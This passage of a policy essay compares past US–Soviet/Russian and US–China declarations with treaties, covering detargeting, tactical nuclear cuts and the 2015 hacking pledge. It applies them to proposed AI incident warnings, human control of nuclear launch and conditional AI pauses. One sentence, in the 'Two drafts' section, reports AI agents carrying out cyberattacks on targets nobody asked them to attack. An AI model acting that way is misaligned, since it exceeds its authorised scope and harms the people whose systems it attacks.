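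If either side broke a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, the breach would be hard to detect, as with the biological ban, but the cheater would gain little, as with the orbital ban. AI in warning systems or autonomous weapons seems closer to the biological case, with breaches hard to detect and more to gain from cheating. Turning a declaration on those subjects into a treaty would not by itself make it much safer to rely on.

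### Climate targets in 2014

A binding agreement also followed one joint announcement by the United States and China. In Beijing in November 2014, President Barack Obama announced that the United States intended to cut its emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025, and Xi announced that China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. Both governments largely wanted these outcomes for domestic reasons, and outsiders could check most of the results from energy statistics, though less reliably for China. UN negotiators adopted the Paris Agreement thirteen months later. They had been working towards a 2015 deadline since 2011, but the announcement probably helped by showing that the two largest emitters would take part. Although the agreement is a treaty, it only requires each country to submit a target and report on it, not to meet it. The two countries' targets stayed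 close to what Obama and Xi had announced, and remained national intentions rather than obligations to each other. The United States has since left the agreement, rejoined it and left again.

### Why sequence does not show cause

People remember these declarations partly because treaties followed. Many others produced no treaty, and a history that starts from treaties will miss them.

If two governments issued 40 declarations and a treaty followed 10 of them, a study of only those 10 treaties would find a declaration before every one, even though only one in four declarations was followed by a treaty. To tell whether declarations help, one would also need to know how often governments reached treaties on similar subjects without a declaration. If that also happened one time in four, declarations would seem to make no difference. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which FAS describes as a model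 for the space treaty, came from a conference that the United States convened without first exchanging promises with Moscow.

Whether a declaration counts as having led to a treaty can depend on which period one considers. In 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty, and the Soviets resumed in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats this moratorium as a success that ended in failure. But the three governments signed a partial test ban less than two years later, so someone working back from that treaty could count the moratorium as its first step.

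A shared cause may also explain both the declaration and the treaty. The historian Walter McDougall called the Outer Space Treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space free of weapons, and Buono reports that many scholars think neither side would have signed if the technology to put weapons in space had been available. On that view, the lack of technology led to both the resolution and the treaty, and the resolution need not have caused the treaty. Another historian, Hal Brands, credits the treaty with creating an atmosphere in which more ambitious treaties became possible, which may be true but is very hard to measure.

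The 1963 declaration may not have been necessary for the Outer Space Treaty, but it settled an argument inside the American government four years before the treaty took effect. In October 1963 the Joint Chiefs wanted the declaration to say "weapons of mass destruction" instead of "nuclear weapons", so that the United States might one day orbit small nuclear weapons to shoot down missiles. Rusk told them that everyone would take the term to include all nuclear weapons, and that if the United States could not say so, it "had better not go into the arrangement at all". The resolution named nuclear weapons, and Article IV of the treaty repeated the phrase. In June 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon was planning this kind of orbital defence, and the State Department concluded that it would violate the treaty.

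## Which declarations stayed promises, and what became of them?

In January 1994 US President Bill Clinton and Russian President Boris Yeltsin promised to stop aiming their long-range nuclear missiles at each other's countries. The promise never became a treaty, and no outsider has confirmed that either government kept it. Other declarations that never became treaties had very different results. Under one set, governments took thousands of nuclear weapons out of service, while a 2022 statement on avoiding nuclear war came seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

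As with the treaties, it helps to ask whether both sides wanted the outcome, whether either could detect a breach, whether anyone was drafting a legal text, and how much time has passed.

### Detargeting in 1994 and 1998

According to the Public Papers of the Presidents (1994), the two presidents announced that they "would direct the detargeting of strategic nuclear missiles" so that none would have a target by 30 May 1994. Britain and Russia made a similar promise in February.

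A missile's crew enters its target coordinates into the guidance computer, so removing the target only means changing data. According to the Federation of American Scientists, three of the four American missile types then carried no target. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference to keep its guidance aligned, so crews set it to points in the open ocean.

Crews could restore the real targets in seconds to minutes. Feiveson (2000), in *How to lengthen the nuclear fuse*, called the pact purely symbolic because the missiles kept their wartime targets in computer memory. In the Congressional Record (1997), a congressman recalled that Bruce Blair, a former launch officer then at the Brookings Institution, had told a House subcommittee that a Russian missile could be retargeted in only 10 seconds. Retargeting would have added little to the roughly half-hour flight time of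 a deliberate attack.

Supporters argued that the pledge would help in an accident, because a missile launched by mistake would not hit a city or a base. Russia was in such disorder in 1994 that American officials feared it might lose control of a weapon, and The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* argued that this made the change worthwhile. But according to the Arms Control Association, Blair disputed even this benefit, arguing that a Russian missile launched by accident would switch back to its main wartime target. If he was right, the pledge gave Americans no protection against an accidental Russian launch, which was the accident they had most reason to fear.

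Neither side could check whether the other had kept its promise, because a missile set to an ocean target looks exactly like one set to Washington. Inspecting a missile's memory would have the same drawbacks as inspecting any other launch software.

China had resisted a similar American proposal because it wanted the United States to promise in return never to use nuclear weapons first. American officials refused, partly because allies such as Japan relied on US nuclear protection. In June 1998 Clinton and President Jiang Zemin agreed on detargeting anyway, making matching promises without the condition China had sought. Arms Control Association's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* quotes Clinton as saying that "we have not changed our position" on first use. China probably gave up little by agreeing, since outside analysts believed that it stored most of its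 warheads apart from their missiles.

At a summit briefing, a White House official said that the most important results were perhaps those on nonproliferation, and mentioned the detargeting agreement first (White House, 1998). Ten days later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*, a Pentagon spokesman said he understood that the two sides had not worked out any details, and that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994. The United States had therefore promised China something it was already doing.

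Detargeting is the closest parallel to a pledge on human control of nuclear weapons. Both concern software and procedures inside a launch system, where engineers can reverse a change faster than any inspector could notice. Both require little of governments that don't expect to launch. The 1994 detargeting pledge was stronger than the Lima sentence in one respect, because each president promised to give his forces an order by a fixed date, while neither leader promised any order in Lima.

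Clinton used the pledge to reassure the public at home. The same congressman complained that Clinton had said 130 times that no Russian missiles were pointed at America's children, and that his senior officials had repeated it 22 times. The claim may have been true each time, but it made Americans sound much safer than a 10-second delay could make them. A president could use the Lima sentence to reassure voters about AI in the same way while software took over more of the warning system.

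### Tactical nuclear weapons in 1991 and 1992

The presidential nuclear initiatives show how much governments can do without a treaty. They covered tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield. President George H. W. Bush announced the first American steps on television on 27 September 1991. He said the United States would take them whatever Moscow did, and invited the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to "go down this road with us". Gorbachev answered eight days later with pledges of his own. Boris Yeltsin took over those pledges when the Soviet Union broke up, and added to them in January 1992.

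| Weapons | Bush | Gorbachev | Yeltsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched | Eliminate all short-range weapons | Eliminate artillery shells, mines and missile warheads | Stop making them and eliminate the stockpile |
| At sea | Remove from ships and attack submarines, destroy many | Remove from ships and similar submarines, destroy some | Eliminate a third |
| Air defence | No pledge | Move warheads to central bases, destroy some | Eliminate half |
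| Air-launched | No pledge, except for land-based naval aircraft | Store them centrally if the United States did too | Eliminate half |

Gorbachev's offer on air-launched weapons was the only conditional one in the table. The United States kept its bombs in Europe, so the condition was never met.

Both governments wanted these cuts. A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 had raised fears that someone might steal or seize Soviet warheads, which were spread across several republics. The Americans also had little use for nuclear artillery whose shells would have landed in a newly reunited Germany. A treaty would have taken too long, since the talks on long-range weapons that ended that July had lasted nine years.

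The United States brought home and later destroyed roughly 2,000 ground-launched warheads, and removed about 500 weapons from ships and submarines. It finished the withdrawals by mid-1992 and dismantled the last nuclear artillery shell in 2003.

The Russian numbers are much less certain. In 2018 Russia's foreign ministry said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75% and stored the rest centrally on Russian territory. Outside estimates of the original Soviet stockpile run from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000, so a 75% cut would leave 3,000 on the lowest estimate and about 5,500 on the highest. American officials have more recently put the total at 1,000 to 2,000, which would mean Russia had cut more than it said. The two governments never agreed on inspections or exchanged full counts, so the Americans had to rely mainly on their own intelligence.

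The promises were also vague, because they were made mainly in speeches. Nobody precisely defined which weapons they covered, or what it meant to eliminate or withdraw a warhead.

The clearest dispute concerns Russia's army. In 2005 a Russian general told the United States that he could not say whether Russia would keep all of its pledges. In 2007 and 2008, senior Russian officers publicly described tactical nuclear weapons as a counterweight to nuclear-armed neighbours in the south and to NATO's large conventional forces. The United States concluded in 2020 that Russia was breaking its promise to eliminate the army's nuclear warheads, because it still had warheads for short-range missiles such as the Iskander. Responding to an earlier accusation, Russia had said that the initiatives were not legally binding but "continue to be relevant". In 2023 Putin said that Russia had moved some tactical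 warheads to Belarus, which is hard to reconcile with keeping them all in central storage at home.

American findings have not been consistent either. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that in 2022 the State Department found Russia in compliance with the initiatives, although the Russian army still had its Iskanders. The following year, the department moved the subject to an appended report. The contents list of the department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) no longer has a separate entry for the initiatives in its old place.

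A broken promise of this kind has no legal consequences. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) generally reserves the word "violation" for legal obligations, whose breach may give other countries a legal remedy, and uses "adherence" for political commitments. The United States could still have answered Russia by reversing its own cuts, but it didn't want its nuclear artillery back. A threat to abandon a promise is weak if everyone knows that the government making the threat would rather keep the promise. An American threat to automate nuclear launches if China did would be weak for the same reason.

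The United States may yet reverse part of Bush's pledge for its own reasons. Bush removed nuclear cruise missiles from attack submarines, among other places, and the United States is now developing one for those submarines.

Even so, the initiatives were a success by most standards. The United States did what it had promised, and Russia gave up most of its tactical weapons. Each country kept the promises it still found useful, or at least harmless.

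### Commercial hacking in 2015

The closest parallel in form to the AI lists of September 2026 appeared exactly eleven years earlier, when the United States and China each published a commitment on hacking. In the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), published on 25 September, the two countries agree that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking, if it is intended to give companies a commercial advantage. Item 48 of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), published the next day, has the same wording.

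This was a real promise, and it had more supporting procedures than the AI commitments have. The governments agreed to hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year, starting by the end of 2015, and to review how quickly each side answered requests for help with malicious hacking. They also agreed to set up a hotline for problems that arose in handling those requests.

China had a strong reason to agree. In May 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking. In April 2015 President Barack Obama authorised sanctions against hackers, and by September his administration was reportedly preparing to use them against Chinese companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* quotes Obama's warning, nine days before the deal, that the theft of trade secrets was "an act of aggression that has to stop".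 Obama then announced, with Xi beside him, "a common understanding on the way forward".

Hacking had begun to fall more than a year before the deal. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups that the security company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful intrusions from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them against American organisations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) puts the count for April 2014 at more than 70. The number fell from the middle of that year and dropped again just before Xi's visit, perhaps because China wanted to avoid embarrassment.

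Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, reported a total fall of 90% over two years and quoted security executives who thought China was keeping its word. But Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, warned that FireEye's findings did not prove the deal was working.

Segal seems right. FireEye called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes" and gave other reasons for the decline. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private gain, and the United States had exposed and charged Chinese hackers. American pressure may well have caused both the decline and the promise. FireEye also saw only part of the activity, mostly through its customers, so some hackers may have become better at hiding.

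A breach was hard to prove even when someone detected an intrusion. FireEye found 13 groups still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the deal. Some looked for navigation software, which could help a weapons programme or a commercial rival. Spying for military purposes did not break the promise, so an accuser had to show why the thief wanted the data. The accuser also had to show that the Chinese government had knowingly supported the theft.

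The dialogue met three times by the end of 2016, and in October 2017 the first Trump administration and China said they would keep carrying out the 2015 understanding. But in March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that Chinese hacking of American companies had continued. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the deal's limits. In December the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies, working with China's Ministry of State Security, which was a named participant in the 2015 dialogue. China denied the accusations.

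The threat behind the promise had also weakened. The Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods in July 2018, in a dispute about much more than hacking. China could no longer expect to avoid economic penalties by restraining its hackers, so it had less reason to keep the promise. The tariffs probably don't fully explain the theft, because some of it came earlier.

The 2015 arrangement is a discouraging precedent for the AI incident channel. It had a hotline, a schedule and senior officials in charge, but these did not prevent the breach or settle the dispute about it. They probably still helped with ordinary criminal cases, where both governments wanted the same thing.

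### Four broader statements

In September 1961 John McCloy and Valerian Zorin, the American and Soviet negotiators, agreed on eight principles for complete disarmament but not on inspection. McCloy wanted to check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed, and Zorin compared this to legalised spying. Both governments submitted draft treaties to a new committee in Geneva in 1962, but the talks failed because neither was prepared to disarm completely. They did not fail for lack of a forum, since the same committee later negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

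On 20 April 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and Nikita Khrushchev both announced cuts in their production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Johnson promised to cut production of enriched uranium over four years, for a total reduction of 40% including earlier cuts. Khrushchev said he would stop building two plutonium reactors and make less enriched uranium. The United States already had more than it needed, and stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons that year. Khrushchev lost power in October, and the Soviet Union continued making it until the late 1980s. In January 1964, Johnson had proposed to the Geneva committee that production be halted, with verification, but governments have still not agreed on a treaty.

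In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed twelve Basic Principles of relations. They promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations and recognised that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with that aim, but they did not define the phrase. In June 1973 they signed a formal agreement on preventing nuclear war, but it mainly required the two sides to consult in a crisis. That October, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Brezhnev suggested that he might send troops alone, and the United States put its forces on a higher alert. Each government later accused the other of ignoring the Basic Principles.

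The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, issued a joint statement on 3 January 2022. They repeated the 1985 Geneva sentence on nuclear war and reaffirmed that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at one another or at any other state. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and three days later Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert. The order did not clearly break the statement, because the five governments had promised so little. The reference to targeting shows that the detargeting pledges had survived, at least on paper, for 28 years.

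### What separates the promises from the treaties

The table adds these cases to the four that led to treaties, including the ban on orbital weapons and the missile treaty that followed the Geneva statement.

| Declaration | Did both want it? | Could either see a breach? | Was anyone drafting a treaty? | Time to treaty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament principles, 1961 | Only in words | They disagreed on how | Yes | None in 65 years | Talks failed |
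| No nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963 | Mostly | Only a large deployment | Yes | 3 years 3 months | Largely kept |
| Fissile material cuts, 1964 | Partly | Hardly | Yes | None in 62 years | Soviet production continued |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Only the United States | Hardly | Yes | 2 years 4 months | Soviet Union cheated |
| Basic Principles, 1972 | Only in words | Yes, but no agreed meaning | No | None in 54 years | Each accused the other |
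| Nuclear war statement, 1985 | Yes, but they disagreed about missiles | Yes, with inspectors | Yes | 2 years | Missiles destroyed, treaty ended in 2019 |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991–92 | Yes, at first | Partly | No | None in 35 years | United States kept it, Russia partly |
| Detargeting, 1994 and 1998 | Yes | No | No | None in 32 years | Reaffirmed in 2022, never checked |
| Climate targets, 2014 | Largely | Mostly | Yes | 1 year 1 month | United States left the treaty twice |
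| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Under threat of sanctions | Slowly, and in part | No | None in 11 years | Renewed theft, by US findings |
| Five-power statement, 2022 | Only in words | Little to breach | No | None in almost 5 years | Russian nuclear alert within weeks |

The most consistent difference between the declarations that led to treaties and those that didn't is whether officials were already drafting a treaty or had a forum that could draft one. They did in six of the eleven cases, and four of those six led to treaties, while none of the other five did. If the four treaties had been distributed at random among the eleven cases, the chance of all four falling within those six would be 1 in 22 (15 of the 330 ways to choose four cases from eleven).

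This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because these are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and several entries are debatable. If the 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war counts as a treaty that followed the Basic Principles, a pattern at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Governments also tend to appoint negotiators when they already want a treaty, so that wish may explain the result more than the negotiators do.

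The other questions separate the cases less well. Both sides wanted detargeting, but nobody drafted a treaty, probably because neither government thought it needed one or could have verified it. The biological weapons treaty went ahead even though breaches were almost impossible to detect. The treaties in the table all came within three and a quarter years, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took six and a half, so the two years since Lima are not long enough to rule out a treaty. The fact that nobody is drafting one is a better reason to doubt that it is coming.

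Whether governments kept their promises depended less on having a treaty than on continued self-interest. The United States carried out its tactical weapons pledge without a treaty, while the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty from the start. On this record, the Lima sentence will most likely end up like the detargeting pledge, with both governments continuing to repeat it and neither knowing for certain whether the other has complied.

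## How could a mirrored declaration become a conditional obligation?

The United States and China could make a mirrored declaration conditional by adding a clause on when each side may stop keeping its promise. Governments have written such clauses for about a century, and the clauses have tended to work where a breach was easy to see and the injured side could respond in kind. Warnings about AI incidents partly fit that description, but human control over nuclear weapons does not, so a condition in a nuclear declaration would have to apply to something other than human control itself.

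### Reciprocity clauses

In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments agreed not to use poison gas or bacteriological weapons in war. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many others joined with reservations that made the ban binding only towards other members and ended it towards any enemy that broke it. China attached a condition of reciprocity when it recognised the protocol in 1952, and the United States attached one for chemical weapons when it ratified in 1975.

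The reservations reduced a ban on using gas to a ban on using it first. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany held large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield, probably in large part because each feared retaliation. But Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used it in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas, so being released from the ban did not help them.

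Nobody had agreed on who would decide whether an enemy had used gas, either. In December 1943, German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas. The gas injured hundreds of people, and an American medical officer had to work out whether it had come from the ship or from German bombs. Wrongly blaming the bombs might have set off the retaliation that both sides had avoided.

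The World Court uses a different kind of reciprocity. A state can accept the court's jurisdiction in advance, but only "in relation to any other state accepting the same obligation". Each side can also use the other's exceptions. France had excluded disputes it considered its own domestic affairs, so when it sued Norway in 1955 over unpaid loans, Norway relied on the French exception and the court dismissed the case. Under the same rule, if American drafters exempted military systems from AI incident reporting, China's military systems would be exempt too.

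### The 1994 pledge between China and Russia

In September 1994 Presidents Jiang Zemin and Boris Yeltsin promised that neither country would be the first to use nuclear weapons against the other. China had already made that promise to the whole world. Russia had dropped the Soviet Union's version of the pledge a year earlier, so it was giving China an assurance that it no longer gave to others.

China and Russia's 1994 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first against each other was conditional by its wording. If one side fired, the other could no longer be first, so the drafters didn't need a procedure for suspending the promise. The two governments repeated the pledge in a 2001 treaty of friendship, which made it binding. In 2024 China proposed that all five recognised nuclear powers make a similar pledge to one another.

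The United States and China have no friendship treaty to which they could add a promise about AI. They could still copy the form of a no-first-use pledge, with each promising not to be the first to automate a nuclear launch. But probably nobody would know which country had automated first, whereas the first use of a nuclear weapon would be obvious to everyone.

### Osgood's small steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for two hostile governments to build up reciprocity without negotiating a text. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he recommended roughly this procedure:

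1. Announce a small concession in advance, with a date, and invite the other side to answer with a step of its own choosing.
2. Carry it out on time, whether or not the other side has promised anything.
3. Choose steps that the other side can check and that don't weaken one's own ability to retaliate.
4. Keep going for a while without an answer. If one comes, take a larger step. If the other side takes advantage, respond in proportion and then try again.

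President John F. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". Eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the partial test ban. The treaty was not due to Kennedy's statement alone, because he announced in the same speech that the three governments had already agreed to hold talks. His statement was still a model conditional promise, because it was one sentence long and other countries could detect a breach from the radioactive debris. The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 applied the same idea to thousands of weapons.

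The United States could start by warning China about an AI incident before the two sides have agreed on rules for the channel, and then see whether China does the same.

### Suspension for breach

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to suspend or end it. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The injured party normally has to give notice and wait three months. This right would apply to a treaty on AI even if the treaty didn't mention it.

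In practice, each government decides for itself whether the other has committed a breach. The United States suspended the INF Treaty in February 2019, citing a Russian breach that Russia denied. Russia promptly suspended the treaty too, and no court ruled on who was right.

The two governments were more selective over New START, their treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. That June the United States stopped sending Russia the treaty's notices about the location of missiles and launchers. But both kept notifying each other of ballistic missile launches, as a separate agreement requires. Evidently neither thought it sensible to punish the other by testing missiles without warning.

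### The 1971 duty to warn

The closest precedent for the incident channel is an accident agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* gives its history and text. Two working groups, one on exchanging information about nuclear incidents and the other on improving the hotline, negotiated alongside the main arms talks and had settled the major issues by the summer of 1971.

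Each side promised to notify the other "immediately" of two kinds of event if they could create a risk of nuclear war. One was an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The other was the detection of unidentified objects by warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems. Each side also promised advance notice of launches if the missiles would travel beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

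The agreement was a treaty from the start, and the United States registered it in January 1972 (United Nations, *Agreement on measures to reduce the risk of outbreak of nuclear war*, 1972). It has unlimited duration and provides for consultations, but it has no clause on suspension or withdrawal. If Moscow had failed to report a stray missile, Washington would still have had to warn Moscow about its own, unless Washington invoked the general rules on treaty breach. This duty makes sense because a government that kept quiet about its own accident to punish a rival would risk provoking an attack on itself.

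The public record of the agreement is limited. In November 1979, a training tape gave the American air defence command a false warning of a Soviet attack. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Jimmy Carter days after newspapers reported it. Outsiders learned of the Soviet false alarm of 1983 only after the Cold War. Officials could argue that neither event fell under the agreement, since each side decides for itself whether something "could create a risk".

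Later agreements were more precise. The 1987 *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* settled who would send and receive notices. In 1988 the two governments extended the duty of advance notice to all launches of long-range ballistic missiles from land or submarines. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* explains that earlier agreements had covered only some of these launches. The two sides took seventeen years to make the vague duty precise, but it was in force throughout.

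### Two drafts

The table applies these precedents to the incident channel and to human control. The time limits are only illustrative.

| Element | Incident warnings | Human control of nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Warn within 24 hours of learning that an AI system from one's own country has entered a network in the other by accident | Keep a person in control of every launch decision, and never raise the alert level on an AI assessment alone |
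| Condition | The other side has not withheld a warning it owed | None for the duty. Exchanges on false alarms continue while the other side publishes its rules and hosts an exercise each year |
| Evidence | Network records, and a written explanation within 14 days | The published rules, and what observers see at the exercises |
| Response | Suspend routine warnings for up to a year, but never warnings of incidents that could kill people or trigger a military alert | Suspend the exchanges, but never human control |
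| Exit | 90 days' notice | 30 days' notice for the exchanges, a year's public notice for the duty |

A recent incident shows how the first draft would work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. If one of the targets had been in China, the draft would have required the United States to warn Beijing within 24 hours of an American official learning of the attack.

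A government could evade that deadline by not finding out about such incidents, so each side would need a domestic rule that makes companies report them to the government quickly. The duty has to exclude deliberate spying, since no government would report its own. This exclusion leaves a loophole, because if China found an American AI system in one of its networks and had received no warning, it couldn't easily tell whether Washington had hidden an accident or was spying.

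The threat of suspension is also a weak deterrent when discovery is unlikely or the suspension is short. Suppose each side has one reportable incident a year, the embarrassment of reporting it counts as a loss of 1, and a warning from the other side is worth 3. A side that hides an incident avoids a loss of 1. If the other side finds out and both stop sending warnings for a year, the side that hid the incident loses 3 but avoids another loss of 1, so the suspension leaves it 2 worse off. Hiding the incident is therefore worthwhile unless the chance of discovery is at least 50%. A two-year suspension lowers that threshold to 25%. With a three-month suspension, hiding is worthwhile even if discovery is certain.

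A longer suspension deters more, but it hurts the innocent side as much as the guilty one. Exempting the most dangerous incidents weakens the threat further, because it leaves less to suspend. The exemption still seems right, for the same reason that Washington and Moscow kept announcing their missile launches in 2023. The suspension clause would probably be more useful as a measured response for the injured side, short of abandoning the channel, than as a deterrent to hiding incidents.

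### Why human control needs a different condition

The obvious conditional version of the Lima sentence would be that each side keeps humans in control of nuclear launches for as long as the other does. This would be a bad rule. If China automated its launch decisions, doing the same would not protect the United States. The United States could still retaliate from its submarines on a president's order, and automating its own launches would only add a second machine that could start a war by mistake.

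Suppose each automated system had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of launching by accident. With one such system, the risk over ten years would be about 1%. If the other side automated in response, the risk would be about 2%.

A false alarm could also release both governments. American analysts might mistake a software update or an exercise for automation and tell the president that China had broken its promise. If he automated in response, China would have good evidence of a US breach and be free to do the same. Even if each side had only a 2% chance per year of making such a mistake, the chance of at least one within ten years would be about one in three. The true annual chance may be higher than 2%, because it's hard to check how a launch system works.

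Treaty law recognises that some duties shouldn't depend on the other side's conduct. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, so a government can't start killing prisoners because its enemy has. A similar argument applies to human control over nuclear weapons, because an accidental launch would endanger people who didn't break the promise.

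The second draft therefore makes human control unconditional and attaches the condition to benefits that either side could safely withdraw, such as case studies of false alarms and invitations to exercises. Both sides would have some reason to want these benefits, and suspending them by mistake would do little harm.

However, a government could meet this condition while secretly automating a launch. The benefits are also small. Access to advanced chips would be a much bigger reward for China, but offering it would make nuclear safety depend on the most contested issue in the relationship. It seems better to accept a weak incentive, because both governments already have selfish reasons to keep humans in control.

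### Current proposals

Most current proposals for a conditional deal concern the pace of AI development, a much larger subject than either draft covers. Amodei's September 2026 essay proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, companies should give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to without waiting for its rivals. Second, democratic countries should coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

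*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. In effect, a promise to slow down by more than that lead has to be conditional. If the lead were six months, American companies could slow down by six months regardless of what China did, but any further slowdown would depend on China.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the incident channel and again urged coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two positions are compatible if he doubts that anyone can meet the condition.

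Others want the United States to move first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This resembles Osgood's scheme, but the first step is much larger. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a unilateral slowdown could not be enough.

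In an earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start with domestic limits that could later expand into international ones. They argue that these limits would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a conditional pause for companies, in which one company pauses training and resumes if its pause doesn't lead others to follow. He warns that this isn't simply an easier request than an ordinary pause, because the company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing. Governments would have the same problem.

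Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib rely more on pressure in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They argue that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. The proposal with the most formal mechanisms is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used in AI training and verify the limits by tracking chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) makes a more modest recommendation: use the existing AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them.

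Chinese scholars have concentrated on the channel. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests that the two governments name the departments responsible and clarify which incidents require notification. His colleague Zhou Bo wants "clear conditions for when contact should be initiated" and, if possible, common rules. Their suggestions, made just before the September announcement, cover the duty in the first draft quite well, but neither scholar proposed suspending that duty if the other side failed to report.

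The governments have been more cautious. Bessent told his New York audience in November that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", The Straits Times reported, but he expected competition over AI to continue. He did not propose making any AI promise conditional. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump had earlier dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders called Amodei's warnings fearmongering intended to help the United States. By the September summit, Xi was proposing that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

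China officially prefers the United Nations as the main forum, but this is probably only a small complication. A conditional promise works best between two governments that can monitor and respond to each other, so it fits poorly in a text for nearly 200 countries. But China has accepted bilateral commitments on AI, and the two governments could register a binding agreement with the UN, as Washington did in 1972.

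### Unequal capabilities, distrust, chips and Taiwan

A reciprocal promise can be unfair when one side is far ahead. Feith (2026) told the Senate banking committee that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. If the US and China both agreed never to train a model above the current American level, China could catch up while American companies stayed there. If both agreed to halve their rate of progress, China would stay behind for longer. Washington would presumably prefer the second rule and Beijing the first.

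Negotiators could combine the two, for example with a slowdown now and a common ceiling later. Incident warnings are easier. The United States may have more incidents to report while its companies run the most advanced models, but China would then receive more warnings. This balance would change if Chinese companies caught up.

Distrust alone is not a strong objection to a conditional obligation, because two governments that trusted each other wouldn't need the condition. Each must still believe that the other wants the deal for the stated reason. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Chinese reporting, quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang calling Amodei's argument contradictory. Amodei asks for China's cooperation on pacing AI while proposing restrictions that he hopes will "widen America's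 lead significantly". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University attributes the restrictions to Anthropic's commercial interests.

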